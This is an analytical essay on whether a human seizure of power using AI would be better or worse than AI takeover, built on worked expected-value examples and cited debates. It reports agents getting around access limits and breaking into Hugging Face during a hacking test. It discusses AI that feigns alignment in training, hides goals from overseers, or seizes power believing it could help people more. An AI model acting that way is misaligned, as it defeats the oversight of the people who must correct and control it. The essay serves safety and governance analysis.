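Several countries could control powerful AI together, which would stop any one government from using it against the rest. Hadshar is wary of merging all development into a single international project, because whoever captured the project would control all of it. She and MacAskill prefer something closer to the Intelsat satellite network. According to Qureshi's summary of the interview, an international body would set the rules and give contracts to several competing developers. If one developer gave its model a secret loyalty, the others would have a commercial reason to look for it.

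The members of a joint AI project would have to agree on how to divide the votes and where to put the computers. When Intelsat began in 1964, the American member, Comsat, had about 61% of the votes. The United States might demand a similar share in an AI project, and other countries would then have to trust it not to use its majority against them. Whichever country housed the data centres could send in soldiers, so members would want them spread over several countries, with no site able to run the most powerful systems alone. The project would also need both the United States and China, or some way to stop whichever stayed out from racing ahead. Their governments would have to let foreign inspectors into facilities they regard as vital to national security, which is probably the hardest condition to meet.

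### Wide access with limits

A third possibility is to keep something like today's arrangement, in which anyone who pays can use powerful AI but companies block requests for help with weapons. The commenter who suggested the Moon thought this had worked fairly well so far, and wanted a more democratic way to choose the restrictions. Most people would get the benefits, and nobody would need to read their messages to look for hidden data centres. But the companies would still have unrestricted versions, so they would need outside supervision. The restrictions would also have to hold even if someone stole the AI or users made clever attempts to get around them.

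Powerful open models, even if they weren't the most powerful, might add some protection against tyranny. Herd compares this to private gun ownership, which can't defeat an army but may make oppression harder. He doubts the comparison holds for long, because a ruler with superintelligence would not need loyal soldiers and could control what everyone heard about any rebels. Weaker AI might be more useful earlier, by helping journalists and courts notice an attempt to take power while people could still stop it.

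Herd describes one way to police dangerous AI without giving anyone complete power. AI systems that everyone could inspect would watch for forbidden weapons and answer only narrow security questions, while encryption kept the rest of the information private. Several parties would share control. This would require inspection software that nobody could secretly change, and agreement on what it should look for. It would also require a force to act on alarms, which could itself become a threat.

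Governments could loosen the limits as defences improved. The reader on the forum gave the example of a world that could stop mirror life but not insect-sized drones. That world could safely release AI able to design mirror life while keeping AI able to design the drones under control. But installing defences everywhere takes time, so a few people would still have to control the strongest AI for a while, and they might never decide that the world was ready. A legislature could reduce this risk by listing the required defences in advance and having independent testers judge whether they were in place, rather than the people who control the AI.

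## Human rule compared with takeover by AI systems

Herd's case for concentrated power depends partly on the danger from AI that nobody controls. If a dozen companies and governments race to build superintelligence, any of them might build a system that takes power for itself. A usurper who built it first could shut down the other projects. Someone who expects AI takeover by default might therefore accept even an unpleasant dictator to avoid it. This reasoning holds only if AI takeover would be worse than the dictator and the power grab would make AI takeover less likely, and people dispute both claims.

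### Why AI might have better values than people

Davidson doubts that AI takeover would be worse than human takeover. He published *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* as a rough note in January 2025 and revised it that May. He argues that evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty whenever they were advantageous, and that people learn during their lives that small selfish acts often succeed, since nobody can read their thoughts or watch them all the time. Developers, however, can watch an AI system constantly during training and try to reward only good behaviour. Davidson thought the AI systems of 2025 were already more patient, honest and selfless than people, and he expects future ones to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

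He also sees a problem with extrapolating from those systems. Developers are running out of internet text, so future AI will learn more from automated tasks such as programming, where software checks only whether the AI succeeded, not whether it was kind. Davidson expects this to produce drives such as making steady progress and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI with few other drives might fill the future with activity that has no value to anyone. AI that counsels people would probably get much more training in kindness than AI that runs a factory. As one remedy, he suggests training a programming AI inside a simulated company and grading both its code and how it treats its colleagues and customers.

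A commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* collected experiments on how language models behave in simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. But models differed a lot. In another experiment, AI agents could donate to one another over several generations. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate, while those based on GPT-4o ended up refusing to help one another. The commenter pointed out that the models had nothing to lose, which makes generosity easy. These models are also long out of date.

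### Conditioning on takeover

The comparison should be between the people who would seize the world and the AI systems that would, rather than between the average person and the average AI system, because most people would never do it and most AI systems might not either. Davidson calls this conditioning on takeover, which means revising an estimate of someone's values given that they took over.

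Suppose, using invented numbers, that people's values average 50 on a scale of moral quality, with a standard deviation of 10. AI systems' values average 60, but with a standard deviation of 30, because nobody knows much about what future AI will want. Both follow a bell curve, and any person or AI system that scores below 40 seizes power. The people who seize power then score about 35 on average, and the AI systems about 22. AI systems are better on average, but those that seize power are worse than the people who do, because the wider spread puts more AI systems at the very bottom. Davidson draws a similar graph, in which an AI that seized power would also use the future's resources less well than a human usurper.

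But he adds that this framing isn't quite right. Developers try to give AI good values, and they also try to make it "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. An AI takeover shows that the corrigibility training failed. It is weaker evidence about the AI's values, since an AI that cared about people might still seize power if it thought it could help them more that way.

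Suppose, on the same scale, that an AI with good values scores 80, one with bad values scores 0, and 25% of AI systems have bad values, so the average is again 60. If the chance of bad values is 50% among the systems that take over, their average falls to 40, which is still above the human usurpers' 35. If the chance is 75%, their average falls to 20. The AI average is higher than the human one as long as the chance is below about 56%. The human average needs a similar correction, because well-meaning people with few scruples might also stage a coup. If this raises it from 35 to 45, the threshold falls to about 44%.

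Davidson weighs competence as well as the risk of a sadistic or vengeful human ruler. An AI that managed to take over would have to be extremely capable, so he expects it to avoid disastrous blunders, for example in handling threats. He thinks this is very important, although a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid the same mistakes. Overall, he leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

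One reader of the same arguments thought, with significant uncertainty, that human takeover would be better in expectation than AI takeover. Another thought the answer depends on which humans would otherwise be in control. If a company's security is poor, the person who seizes power is likely to be someone able and willing to steal its AI, and this reader expected takeover by a typical thief to be worse than a typical AI takeover. If security is good, the people in control would probably be better than such a thief, but an AI that took over would still be one willing to scheme against humans.

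### Whether good behaviour would last

Critics of Davidson's argument think good behaviour in current models may reveal little about far more capable ones. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* summarises the usual reasoning. Developers train AI on tasks they can easily grade, in situations where it can't cause a disaster. Later the AI becomes much more intelligent and perhaps gains control of weapons that could overthrow governments. It then has options it never had in training, such as replacing people with puppets, and nobody has seen how it behaves when it has them.

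A commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour would get it the chance to pursue them later. Training would then reward a kind AI and a patient, hostile one equally, and developers could not tell them apart. On this view, a takeover would be little evidence that an AI has bad values, because we should have expected bad values from the start.

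Another commenter compared Claude to an alien that has landed on Earth, learned the language and realised that people will kill it unless it is nice. A sceptic replied that such a model should turn nasty if researchers tricked it into believing that it already ruled the world, and asked whether anyone had evidence of that. The commenter admitted that the current Claude would probably stay nice, and said the worry was about its much more capable successors. The claim is therefore hard to test before those successors exist, although a model that turned nasty in such a test would be strong evidence for it.

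Davidson also doubts that AI would care about alien things. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AI systems pick up, so an AI's goals should at least be recognisable. A critic answered that AI systems often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. For example, one model trained to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead, because the pictures of tumours tended to have rulers in them. Someone else replied that this shows an AI may not care about what people want, but doesn't show that it would care about something people can't understand. Even so, a goal can be easy to understand and still be worthless, such as filling the galaxy with rulers.

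Forethought, discussing a deliberate handover of control to AI, argues that if there are no objective moral facts, philosophically reflective AI systems would produce an upgraded version of human values. That is plausible if the systems start with values close to human ones, but an AI that seized power against its developers' will may not have started with such values.

Much of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is. One commenter thought Davidson was right only if alignment is easy. The commenter thought that training AI mostly on text, with a little human feedback, might be fairly safe, but that rewarding it for results, as OpenAI did with o1, was likely to be much harder to get right. Developers have since relied heavily on rewarding results. Davidson's defenders answered that developers can still shape an AI's values by choosing the data it learns from. The difficulty of alignment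 affects both how often AI takes over and how bad its values are when it does. In the illustration above, if 90% of the AI systems that took over had bad values, their average score would be 8.

### What would be left for people

A human ruler would almost certainly want some other people to exist, but an AI might not. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation, with a 25% chance of human extinction. The main danger is that an AI that didn't care about people would destroy the conditions they need while it expanded its industry. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a tiny amount of concern might be enough to save them.

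Greenblatt thinks it is perhaps 85% likely that an AI would have at least this much motivation, either because it cared slightly about people or because others, such as aliens it met later, would reward it. A commenter put the chance at no more than 10–15%. Slight concern would also do little to protect people during the takeover if killing them made victory more likely. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects people to fight back rather than die passively as industry expanded, so he thinks the result would probably be either relatively few deaths or extinction. Any survivors would have no control over the future.

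Most commenters on Davidson's post assumed that a human ruler would at least avoid extinction, but one disputed even this. Past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, but the commenter thought Hitler might well have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with AI. Another answered that nearly everything people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, even if only to see them cower. The reply was that a dictator might prefer AI companions, which is similar to cousin_it's worry about rulers who create beings they like better.

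Even a few survivors would matter, because they might one day recover. Several commenters thought that human rule would be easier to recover from than AI rule, since a person can die, fall under new influences or come to care about others. A superintelligence could help a dictator avoid all three, so the advantage depends on how thoroughly he guards against them. Another commenter thought that even a cruel dictator would have little interest in other galaxies, so most of the universe might go well while the people near him suffered. A critic replied that someone obsessed with power would send probes to claim everything in reach rather than leave it to people who wanted to live freely.

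People who prioritize avoiding extreme suffering may reverse the ranking. Few goals require an AI to torture anyone, but some people enjoy cruelty or think their enemies deserve it. In the worked example, when the terrible ruler's future had a value of −10, the early power grab was worth −0.075 overall, which was already worse than AI takeover at 0.05. But people who care mainly about those alive now have a strong reason to prefer the dictator if Greenblatt's estimate is even roughly right.

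### Fewer projects, but only one attempt

Even if human rule would be better than AI rule, that favors a power grab only if the grab would reduce the risk of AI takeover. The simplest argument that it would is that fewer projects mean fewer chances for a takeover. If five projects each have an independent 10% chance of building AI that takes over, the chance that at least one does is about 41%, compared with 10% for a single project. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided post about the dangers of a single project, concedes that having many developers may make it harder to agree on high safety standards. A ruler without competitors could also stop for ten years to check his AI, which no company in a race can do without falling behind.

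But several projects can also protect against one another's failures, a safeguard that a single project lacks. If the other developers' AI could contain half of all attempted takeovers, the total risk from five projects would be about 23% instead of 41%. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) points out that if one AI will dominate everything, its builders have only one chance to align it. If the winner of the race fails to align its AI, everyone loses, even if the second-place project would have succeeded.

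The timing also weakens the case for a power grab. A usurper needs AI powerful enough to defeat a government, and AI that powerful might be able to take over by itself. He therefore has to risk an AI takeover before he can protect anyone from one, and can prevent only later failures. He will probably have to hurry, since a rival might be planning the same thing. The prospect of ruling the world gives the leading projects another reason to race, and the fear of being ruled by a competitor gives one even to people who do not want to rule.

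In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson consider the milder case of merging the West's AGI projects into one. They find it very unclear whether this would be good or bad, but think it would probably be bad because of the risk from concentrated power. A lawful joint project could still have inspectors, a published budget and legislative oversight. If the benefit of centralizing is uncertain even with those checks, it should be more uncertain when the group in control has to hide its plans.

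### What secrecy does to safety

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, warns against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025. He guessed at the time that companies typically had an important new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expects them to keep AGI secret for longer because they would fear a public backlash and worry about making competitors race harder. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the AI was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

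That group would face hard choices with little help. For example, its researchers might know how to redesign an AI so that people could monitor its thoughts, but the redesign would take time and money and make the AI less powerful. People who had already taken large risks would be tempted to conclude that the current version was probably fine. Consulting outside experts would make a leak more likely. Kokotajlo also expects company leaders to tell the president about the project early, because a president who is in on the secret will see a whistleblower as a traitor.

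Some alignment failures are easy to notice and repair, but in others the AI tries to hide the problem. Kokotajlo thinks a single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic once people have given the AI enough access and responsibility. He compares AI with SpaceX's rockets, which kept blowing up even though the engineers had detailed simulations and well-understood laws of physics. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals an AI will acquire in training. He thinks secret development will most likely produce a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is aligned.

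Kokotajlo's argument covers any secret AGI project, but a planned power grab makes the problem worse. The plotters could not let outsiders search their AI for hidden loyalties, because a good search would expose the plot. If they trained the AI to conceal its loyalty to them, they would also be teaching it to deceive inspectors, and it might use the same skill to hide other goals from the plotters. They would have a strong motive to make the AI obey them, since their lives might depend on it, but they might not know how.

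A small group seizing power would also depend heavily on AI, because recruiting people is dangerous for a conspiracy. A commenter on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people can judge difficult work only because they have done similar work themselves, and that they gradually lose this ability without noticing if they only review what AI produces. A group that had handed its research, security and planning to AI might still approve every decision but no longer understand what it was approving.

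Kokotajlo used to oppose openness in AGI development because he thought it would intensify the race. He changed his mind after concluding that companies and countries would race about as hard as they could anyway. He now wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, and at least ten thousand outside researchers to have monitored access to them, while the models themselves are kept from terrorists. He thinks this could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search for misalignment. Rival governments would also learn more, but he expects China to find out most of it through spying anyway, much as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while it was kept secret from the US Congress.

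### How much safer a power grab would have to be

The worked example can show how much the power grab would have to reduce the risk of AI takeover to rank higher. Suppose AI takeover has a value of 0.05, as before, and a usurper's rule has a value of 0.375 if his AI obeys him. If neither people nor AI systems seize power, the remaining alternatives average about 0.436. The table gives the risk of AI takeover below which the early power grab has the higher value.

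| Risk of AI takeover without an early power grab | Risk during and after the power grab has to be below |
|---|---|
| 15% | No level is low enough |
| 30% | 17% |
| 50% | 41% |

The 50% in the last row is Christiano's estimate for a world that builds AI as fast and as easily as it can. At that level, a power grab would have to lower the risk by only about nine percentage points to come out ahead. It would probably do so if the plotters' AI was much safer than everyone else's, but their secrecy and haste could easily raise the risk instead. If Davidson is right and AI takeover is worth at least as much as a usurper's rule, even a power grab that removed the risk completely would still not come out ahead in this example.

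An international agreement could also remove competition without a usurper. Kokotajlo thinks a serious slowdown needs such an agreement, and he has since set out a way to delay superintelligence in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. An agreement that worked would give researchers the extra time that a lone ruler might allow them, and they could check AI in the open. Countries might not keep the agreement, but a usurper might not stop to check the AI that had just put him in power either.

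## Whether the argument justifies taking the chance

People who expect the present course to end in disaster can argue that a drastic, risky alternative may be worth trying, even one that nobody would choose in better circumstances. Similarly, an ice hockey team one goal down with a minute left will often swap its goalkeeper for an extra attacker, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

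Herd has made a mild version of this argument. In the discussion of his debate with cousin_it, he defended leaving open models legal for now, despite the danger, by writing that the situation looks dire and "we're going to have to take some chances". He wasn't calling for a coup. Near the end of *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he calls his conclusions "far too uncertain to bet the future on".

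In one reply, though, he went further. He agreed that good people might refuse even a bloodless takeover, but he expected them to drop their moral objections once their AGI told them that the future would probably go much worse otherwise. He thought this would be sensible if the AGI was smart enough to be reliable on the question. But an AGI that smart could still be dishonest. If it wanted power for itself, it would have a good reason to recommend a takeover, because its operator would then have to put it in charge of almost everything.

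Unlike the hockey team, the world still has something to lose, even on a very gloomy forecast, because permanent rule by a sadist could be worse than extinction. Many reasons for gloom are also reasons not to take the chance. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard should expect a usurper's AI to disobey the usurper too, and someone who thinks powerful people are callous should expect the usurper to be callous. Pessimism about cooperation between companies and between countries does specifically favour a power grab, because a single ruler wouldn't need that cooperation.

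### Whether the safer options are closed

Herd's argument assumes that the world probably won't slow down, and the events of 2026 were the first serious test of this.

AI companies did stop some of their work. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, after another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. It would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press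 reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026).

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a while, even with enormous revenue at stake. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again, and its rivals didn't wait. Within a week of OpenAI's September announcement, Google presented a new frontier model, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026). A company can also withdraw a promise to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) describes how Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors.

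On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg did not agree, and implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). Evaluators might notice a dangerous model or a hidden loyalty, but they would not slow the race without industry coordination, which Anthropic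 can't provide alone.

Governments also took limited steps. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, after he met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China on superintelligence. Under that agreement, covered in Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026), the next exchange was due by November.

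Gambling on a power grab is justified only if the chance of an enforced slowdown is so low that gambling is better than continuing to work for one. Suppose that the future is worth 0.6 with an enforced slowdown and 0.3285 without one, the figure from the worked example when a shared outcome has a probability of only 15%. A completed power grab is worth 0.375. If the chance of a slowdown is above about 17%, continuing to work for one is better even than a power grab that can't fail. Nobody knows whether the real chance is above or below 17%. Pessimists can fairly point out that the year's biggest scares led to promises and talks but no binding limit on the pace of development. But leading developers stopped training and rival governments began to talk within a few months, which makes it hard to believe that the chance is close to zero.

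### Three separate claims

Someone who accepts the argument from pessimism could conclude that a completed power grab would be no worse than the alternatives, that preventing power grabs deserves less effort, or that somebody should attempt one. Evidence for one of these claims may provide little support for the others.

If a completed power grab were no worse than the alternatives, preventing one would be less important. In the worked example, a future without an early power grab was worth only 0.0035 more than a future with one, so reducing the chance of a power grab by ten percentage points would add just 0.00035. Moving ten percentage points of probability from AI takeover to the other alternatives would add about 0.039, over 100 times as much. On these figures, someone who could work against only one of the two dangers should work against AI takeover. But the ratio is very sensitive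 to how bad the worst rulers are. If the future under a terrible ruler is worth −5 instead of −1, work against power grabs adds about a third as much as work against AI takeover.

Davidson has argued that working to prevent coups would be a good use of effort even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people do it. A critic answered that on this assumption a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen. If a human takeover destroyed 10% of the future's value and prevented an AI takeover that would destroy all of it, the world would gain whenever the risk of AI takeover was above 10%.

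This answer assumes that the coup removes the risk of an AI takeover. But the plotter faces that risk during the coup itself, and if his AI then hands him the power, it probably wouldn't have taken over anyway. Suppose AI is safe in 80% of cases and takes power for itself in the other 20%, whether or not a person tries first. The coup then prevents no AI takeovers and lowers the average value of the future from 0.8 to 0.72 (80% of 0.9). The AI's obedience during the coup also might not be strong evidence that it is safe, since it might only seem loyal.

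Much of the work on preventing power grabs would still be useful if they turned out to be less bad than people think. For example, an audit that searches a model for a secret loyalty to its maker may also find goals nobody intended. Some measures could involve trade-offs, since supporting several rival projects divides power but may also intensify a race between them. It therefore makes more sense to judge each safeguard separately than to give up on prevention as a whole.

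### How likely success would have to be

The claim that somebody should attempt a power grab is much stronger, because attempts can fail. A failed coup might start a civil war, give the surviving government an excuse for emergency rule, or leave powerful AI running with nobody in control. Herd's prediction of good results concerns a person who already holds secure power, so it leaves out the risk of a failed attempt.

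Suppose a successful attempt is worth 0.375, a failed one 0.1, and not trying 0.3285. If p is the probability of success, the attempt breaks even when

p × 0.375 + (1 − p) × 0.1 = 0.3285

which gives a p of about 83%. The table shows how this changes with the damage that a failure does and with the value of not trying.

| Value of a failed attempt | Success needed if not trying is worth 0.3285 | Success needed if not trying is worth 0.25 |
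|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 29% |

If not trying is worth 0.3785, as in the original worked example, no chance of success would be high enough to justify trying, because even a successful attempt is worth less than that.

Past plotters have succeeded much less than 83% of the time. In *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded, even though plotters only had to hold power for a week to count as successful. At a success rate of one in two, the attempt in the example is worth about 0.24, far below 0.3285. A group with AGI that was far ahead of everyone else might have better odds, but no one could know this in advance, since nobody has ever tried to seize power with AGI.

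The 0.375 figure also assumes that the usurper's AI obeys him. A 15% risk of AI takeover lowers it to about 0.326, as before, so not trying would be slightly better even for a plotter who was certain to win.

### Why somebody would probably act by mistake

Well-meaning people who did these calculations carefully would still act too often, as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains. Suppose several groups could each take some drastic step, and each judges for itself whether the step would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate its value and others will underestimate it. If every group acts on its own judgement, the most optimistic group decides for everybody. This resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

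If each of N groups has an independent probability p of wrongly thinking that it should act, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten groups and a 10% chance of error, that is 65%. Bostrom and colleagues also model how the chance of error depends on how harmful the step is. Each group's estimate of the step's value is the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single group wrongly judges the step beneficial about 16% of the time, but with four groups at least one does so about half the time.

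Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. One of the paper's historical cases is uncomfortably similar to a power grab meant to stop a worse one. In 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which prompted Britain to start its own bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he came to think he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to judge whether his decision to tell colleagues was a mistake overall.

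A group can correct for the curse by asking what the step would be worth if every other group had decided against it. In a version of the model where harmful and beneficial steps are equally common, each group should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two groups, or above 1 when there are four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that the curse doesn't affect everyone who acts alone. But to make this correction, a plotter would need to know how many others had considered seizing power and rejected it, and those others are unlikely to have told anyone.

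The groups could also vote and accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out the people who will have to live with the decision, as well as groups that never developed the ability because they thought using it would be wrong. Both problems would be severe in a vote on a power grab, because a power grab would affect everyone on Earth and the groups with the most respect for the law would be the least likely to have prepared for one.

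*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record seems to favour people who acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They suspect people remember successes better than failures. In any case, Ellsberg gave the public information and left it to decide what to do, whereas a usurper takes decisions away from the public, and nobody can overrule him if he is wrong.

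The curse also gives the pessimists one good argument, because it applies when any one party can spoil a plan that needs everyone. If a voluntary pause requires ten developers, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause fails 65% of the time. A binding law is less vulnerable, because one company's refusal doesn't release the others from it.

### Self-serving beliefs and the races they start

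Would-be usurpers are likely to make worse mistakes than the groups in the model, whose estimates are too low as often as too high. Someone who would rule the world if a takeover were justified has a strong motive to conclude that it is. If this raised each group's chance of error from 10% to 30%, the chance that at least one would act would be about 97%. The errors would not be fully independent, since the groups would read the same arguments and might consult similar AI systems. Shared errors make it more likely that nobody acts, but also that several groups act at once.

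Such beliefs can do harm even if nobody carries out a coup. Suppose ten groups could seize power, and each values its own rule at 0.6 and rule by any of the others at 0.3. If they all compete and have equal chances, each has an expected value of 0.33, before subtracting whatever the contest destroys. They would all prefer a future worth 0.3785 in which nobody seized power. But a group that expects the others to compete will join in, because staying out would leave it with 0.3.

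Fear of a coup can itself lead to a power grab. A government that worries about an AI company's loyalties might put its own allies in charge of it. The government could describe this as prevention, and perhaps believe it, while making it easier for the head of government to seize power. The allies might also prove less loyal than expected.

### The dispute over pivotal acts

AI researchers were already arguing about a similar gamble in 2022. They use the term "pivotal act" for one drastic step, taken with the help of AGI, that prevents everyone else from building AI that destroys the world. The best-known case for such a step is *AGI Ruin*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that cautious developers can't solve the problem by holding back, because computer chips are everywhere and knowledge of how to build AI keeps spreading. Within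 two years of the first actor becoming able to destroy the world, he expects five others to be able to do so too. He also argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous would be too weak to stop them. His usual example of a powerful enough step is destroying all the world's AI chips. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it to show roughly how much power would be needed.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, agrees that AGI could cause extinction and that the world can't let every project continue. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he argues that a company does harm merely by planning to shut down all the others by force. It would have to hire people who could tolerate such hostility towards the rest of the world, and as the company grew, they would start to distrust one another. Once they had a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before their competitors could defend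 themselves. News of the plan would spread as staff changed jobs, and frightened competitors would take more risks to get ahead. Critch wants humanity to have ways to shut down dangerous AI in an emergency, but he doesn't want AGI companies to prepare them. He thinks the companies should show outsiders what their systems can do and help those outsiders regulate AI.

One commenter doubted this would work, because governments have not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists have demonstrated the danger and everyone understands what a plague is. The commenter thought acting alone was many times more likely to succeed than getting all the major governments to act together, even allowing for the problems Critch describes. Critch replied that this still ignored the harm the plan itself would do in the years before anyone carried it out.

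Another commenter argued that every government would regard the successful team as an enemy and start to rebuild what the team had destroyed, so the team would have to defeat those governments' armies or control their decisions. If that is right, a pivotal act with lasting effects would also be a power grab, even if the team had only wanted to prevent a disaster.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes that many companies and states each carry out part of the change, so that it happens gradually and nobody seems to be taking over the world. Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. Somebody would have to monitor the world's computers. He asked what would happen to countries that refused and who would control the people enforcing the rules. These are fair questions about any plan to stop dangerous AI, including a treaty. But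 a treaty can at least specify who may use force and for what, and its members can dispute decisions in public.

Yudkowsky himself now argues for public law. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* calls for a ban on further increases in AI capabilities and describes a draft treaty. The treaty would move all specialised chips for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. One reader warned that countries would accept an international supervisory body only if its powers were extremely narrow.

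The events of 2026 partly support both sides of this dispute. Within twelve weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, two leading developers had paused some of their training, and the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about superintelligence. Critch had hoped for roughly this reaction to alarming capabilities. But nobody was required to stop, which is roughly what the comparison with virus research would lead us to expect.

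### Objections that don't depend on the results

Some objections to a power grab would remain even if everyone knew it would turn out well. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay from July 2026, rejects any future in which a small group of unelected people controls humanity, however well off everybody is. It does not accept widespread good character among AI systems as a substitute for oversight. It also opposes an AI leaking secrets as Edward Snowden did, although it says American civil liberties are better off because of him.

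One problem is that a global usurper would rule people who hadn't consented. Existing governments don't have every citizen's explicit consent either, but people in a democracy can vote the government out, take it to court or move abroad. The usurper's subjects could do none of these things unless he let them. He might hold a referendum after taking power, but the voters would know that he controlled the police, and they might have heard only his side. A ruler who answers to no one also has no duty to explain his decisions or to compensate the people he harms.

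Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if he never uses it. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but he still depends on the master's mood and has a reason to flatter him. By this standard, a ruler who gave everyone $140,000 a year would still dominate them. Two of Pettit's critics, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, answer that freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a master who almost certainly won't interfere takes very little freedom away. If they are right, Herd's view of human nature matters even more, because only the ruler's character would make interference improbable.

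A usurper might claim that he, or his superintelligence, knows better than the voters. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but denies that their knowledge gives them a right to rule. A doctor can be right about what a patient should eat without having any authority to enforce the diet. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view can accept, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. They could also disagree about whether a superintelligence is an expert, especially if they distrusted the company that trained it.

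These objections count against some of the alternatives too. Nobody would consent to an AI takeover, and the executives in Hadshar's story about Apex AI dominate everyone without staging a coup. If one of these outcomes were certain, refusing to seize power would not save anyone from domination. But many people believe it is wrong to kill one innocent person to prevent two murders, even though fewer people would die. Someone who thinks this way can refuse to take part in a coup without showing that refusing would lead to a better future.

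### When the stakes are extreme

Few people think such rules have no exceptions. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argues that a country may break even the rule against attacking civilians in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is imminent and exceptionally terrible. He thinks Britain could justify bombing German cities while it stood alone and a Nazi victory seemed close. But in his view the emergency ended long before the bombing peaked, so the British killed most of their civilian victims after that justification no longer applied.

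If extinction were close and almost certain, lack of consent would be a weak objection, because most people would presumably agree to almost anything that might save their lives. Suppose the future is worth 0.05 if nobody acts, and a failed attempt is no worse than doing nothing. An attempt with only a 20% chance of success would then be worth 0.115, more than twice the value of doing nothing.

These figures apply only if disaster is almost certain, there is no legal way to prevent it, and the plotter knows how to make his AI safe when nobody else does. Even Christiano's estimate of 50% is far below near-certainty. Somebody who had a safe design could give it to other developers, who also want to survive. They might reject it if it made their systems slower or weaker, which is the sort of behaviour that worries Yudkowsky, but a government could then require them to use it.

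A state can also respond to an emergency without letting anyone seize power. The Roman Republic appointed dictators to deal with particular crises, normally for no more than six months, and for about three centuries they gave up the office afterwards. Later Sulla held it without a time limit, and in 44 BC Caesar became dictator for life. A legislature could give a government temporary powers to shut down dangerous AI projects. The government might try to keep those powers, as Caesar did, but the legislature would still exist and could refuse to renew them.
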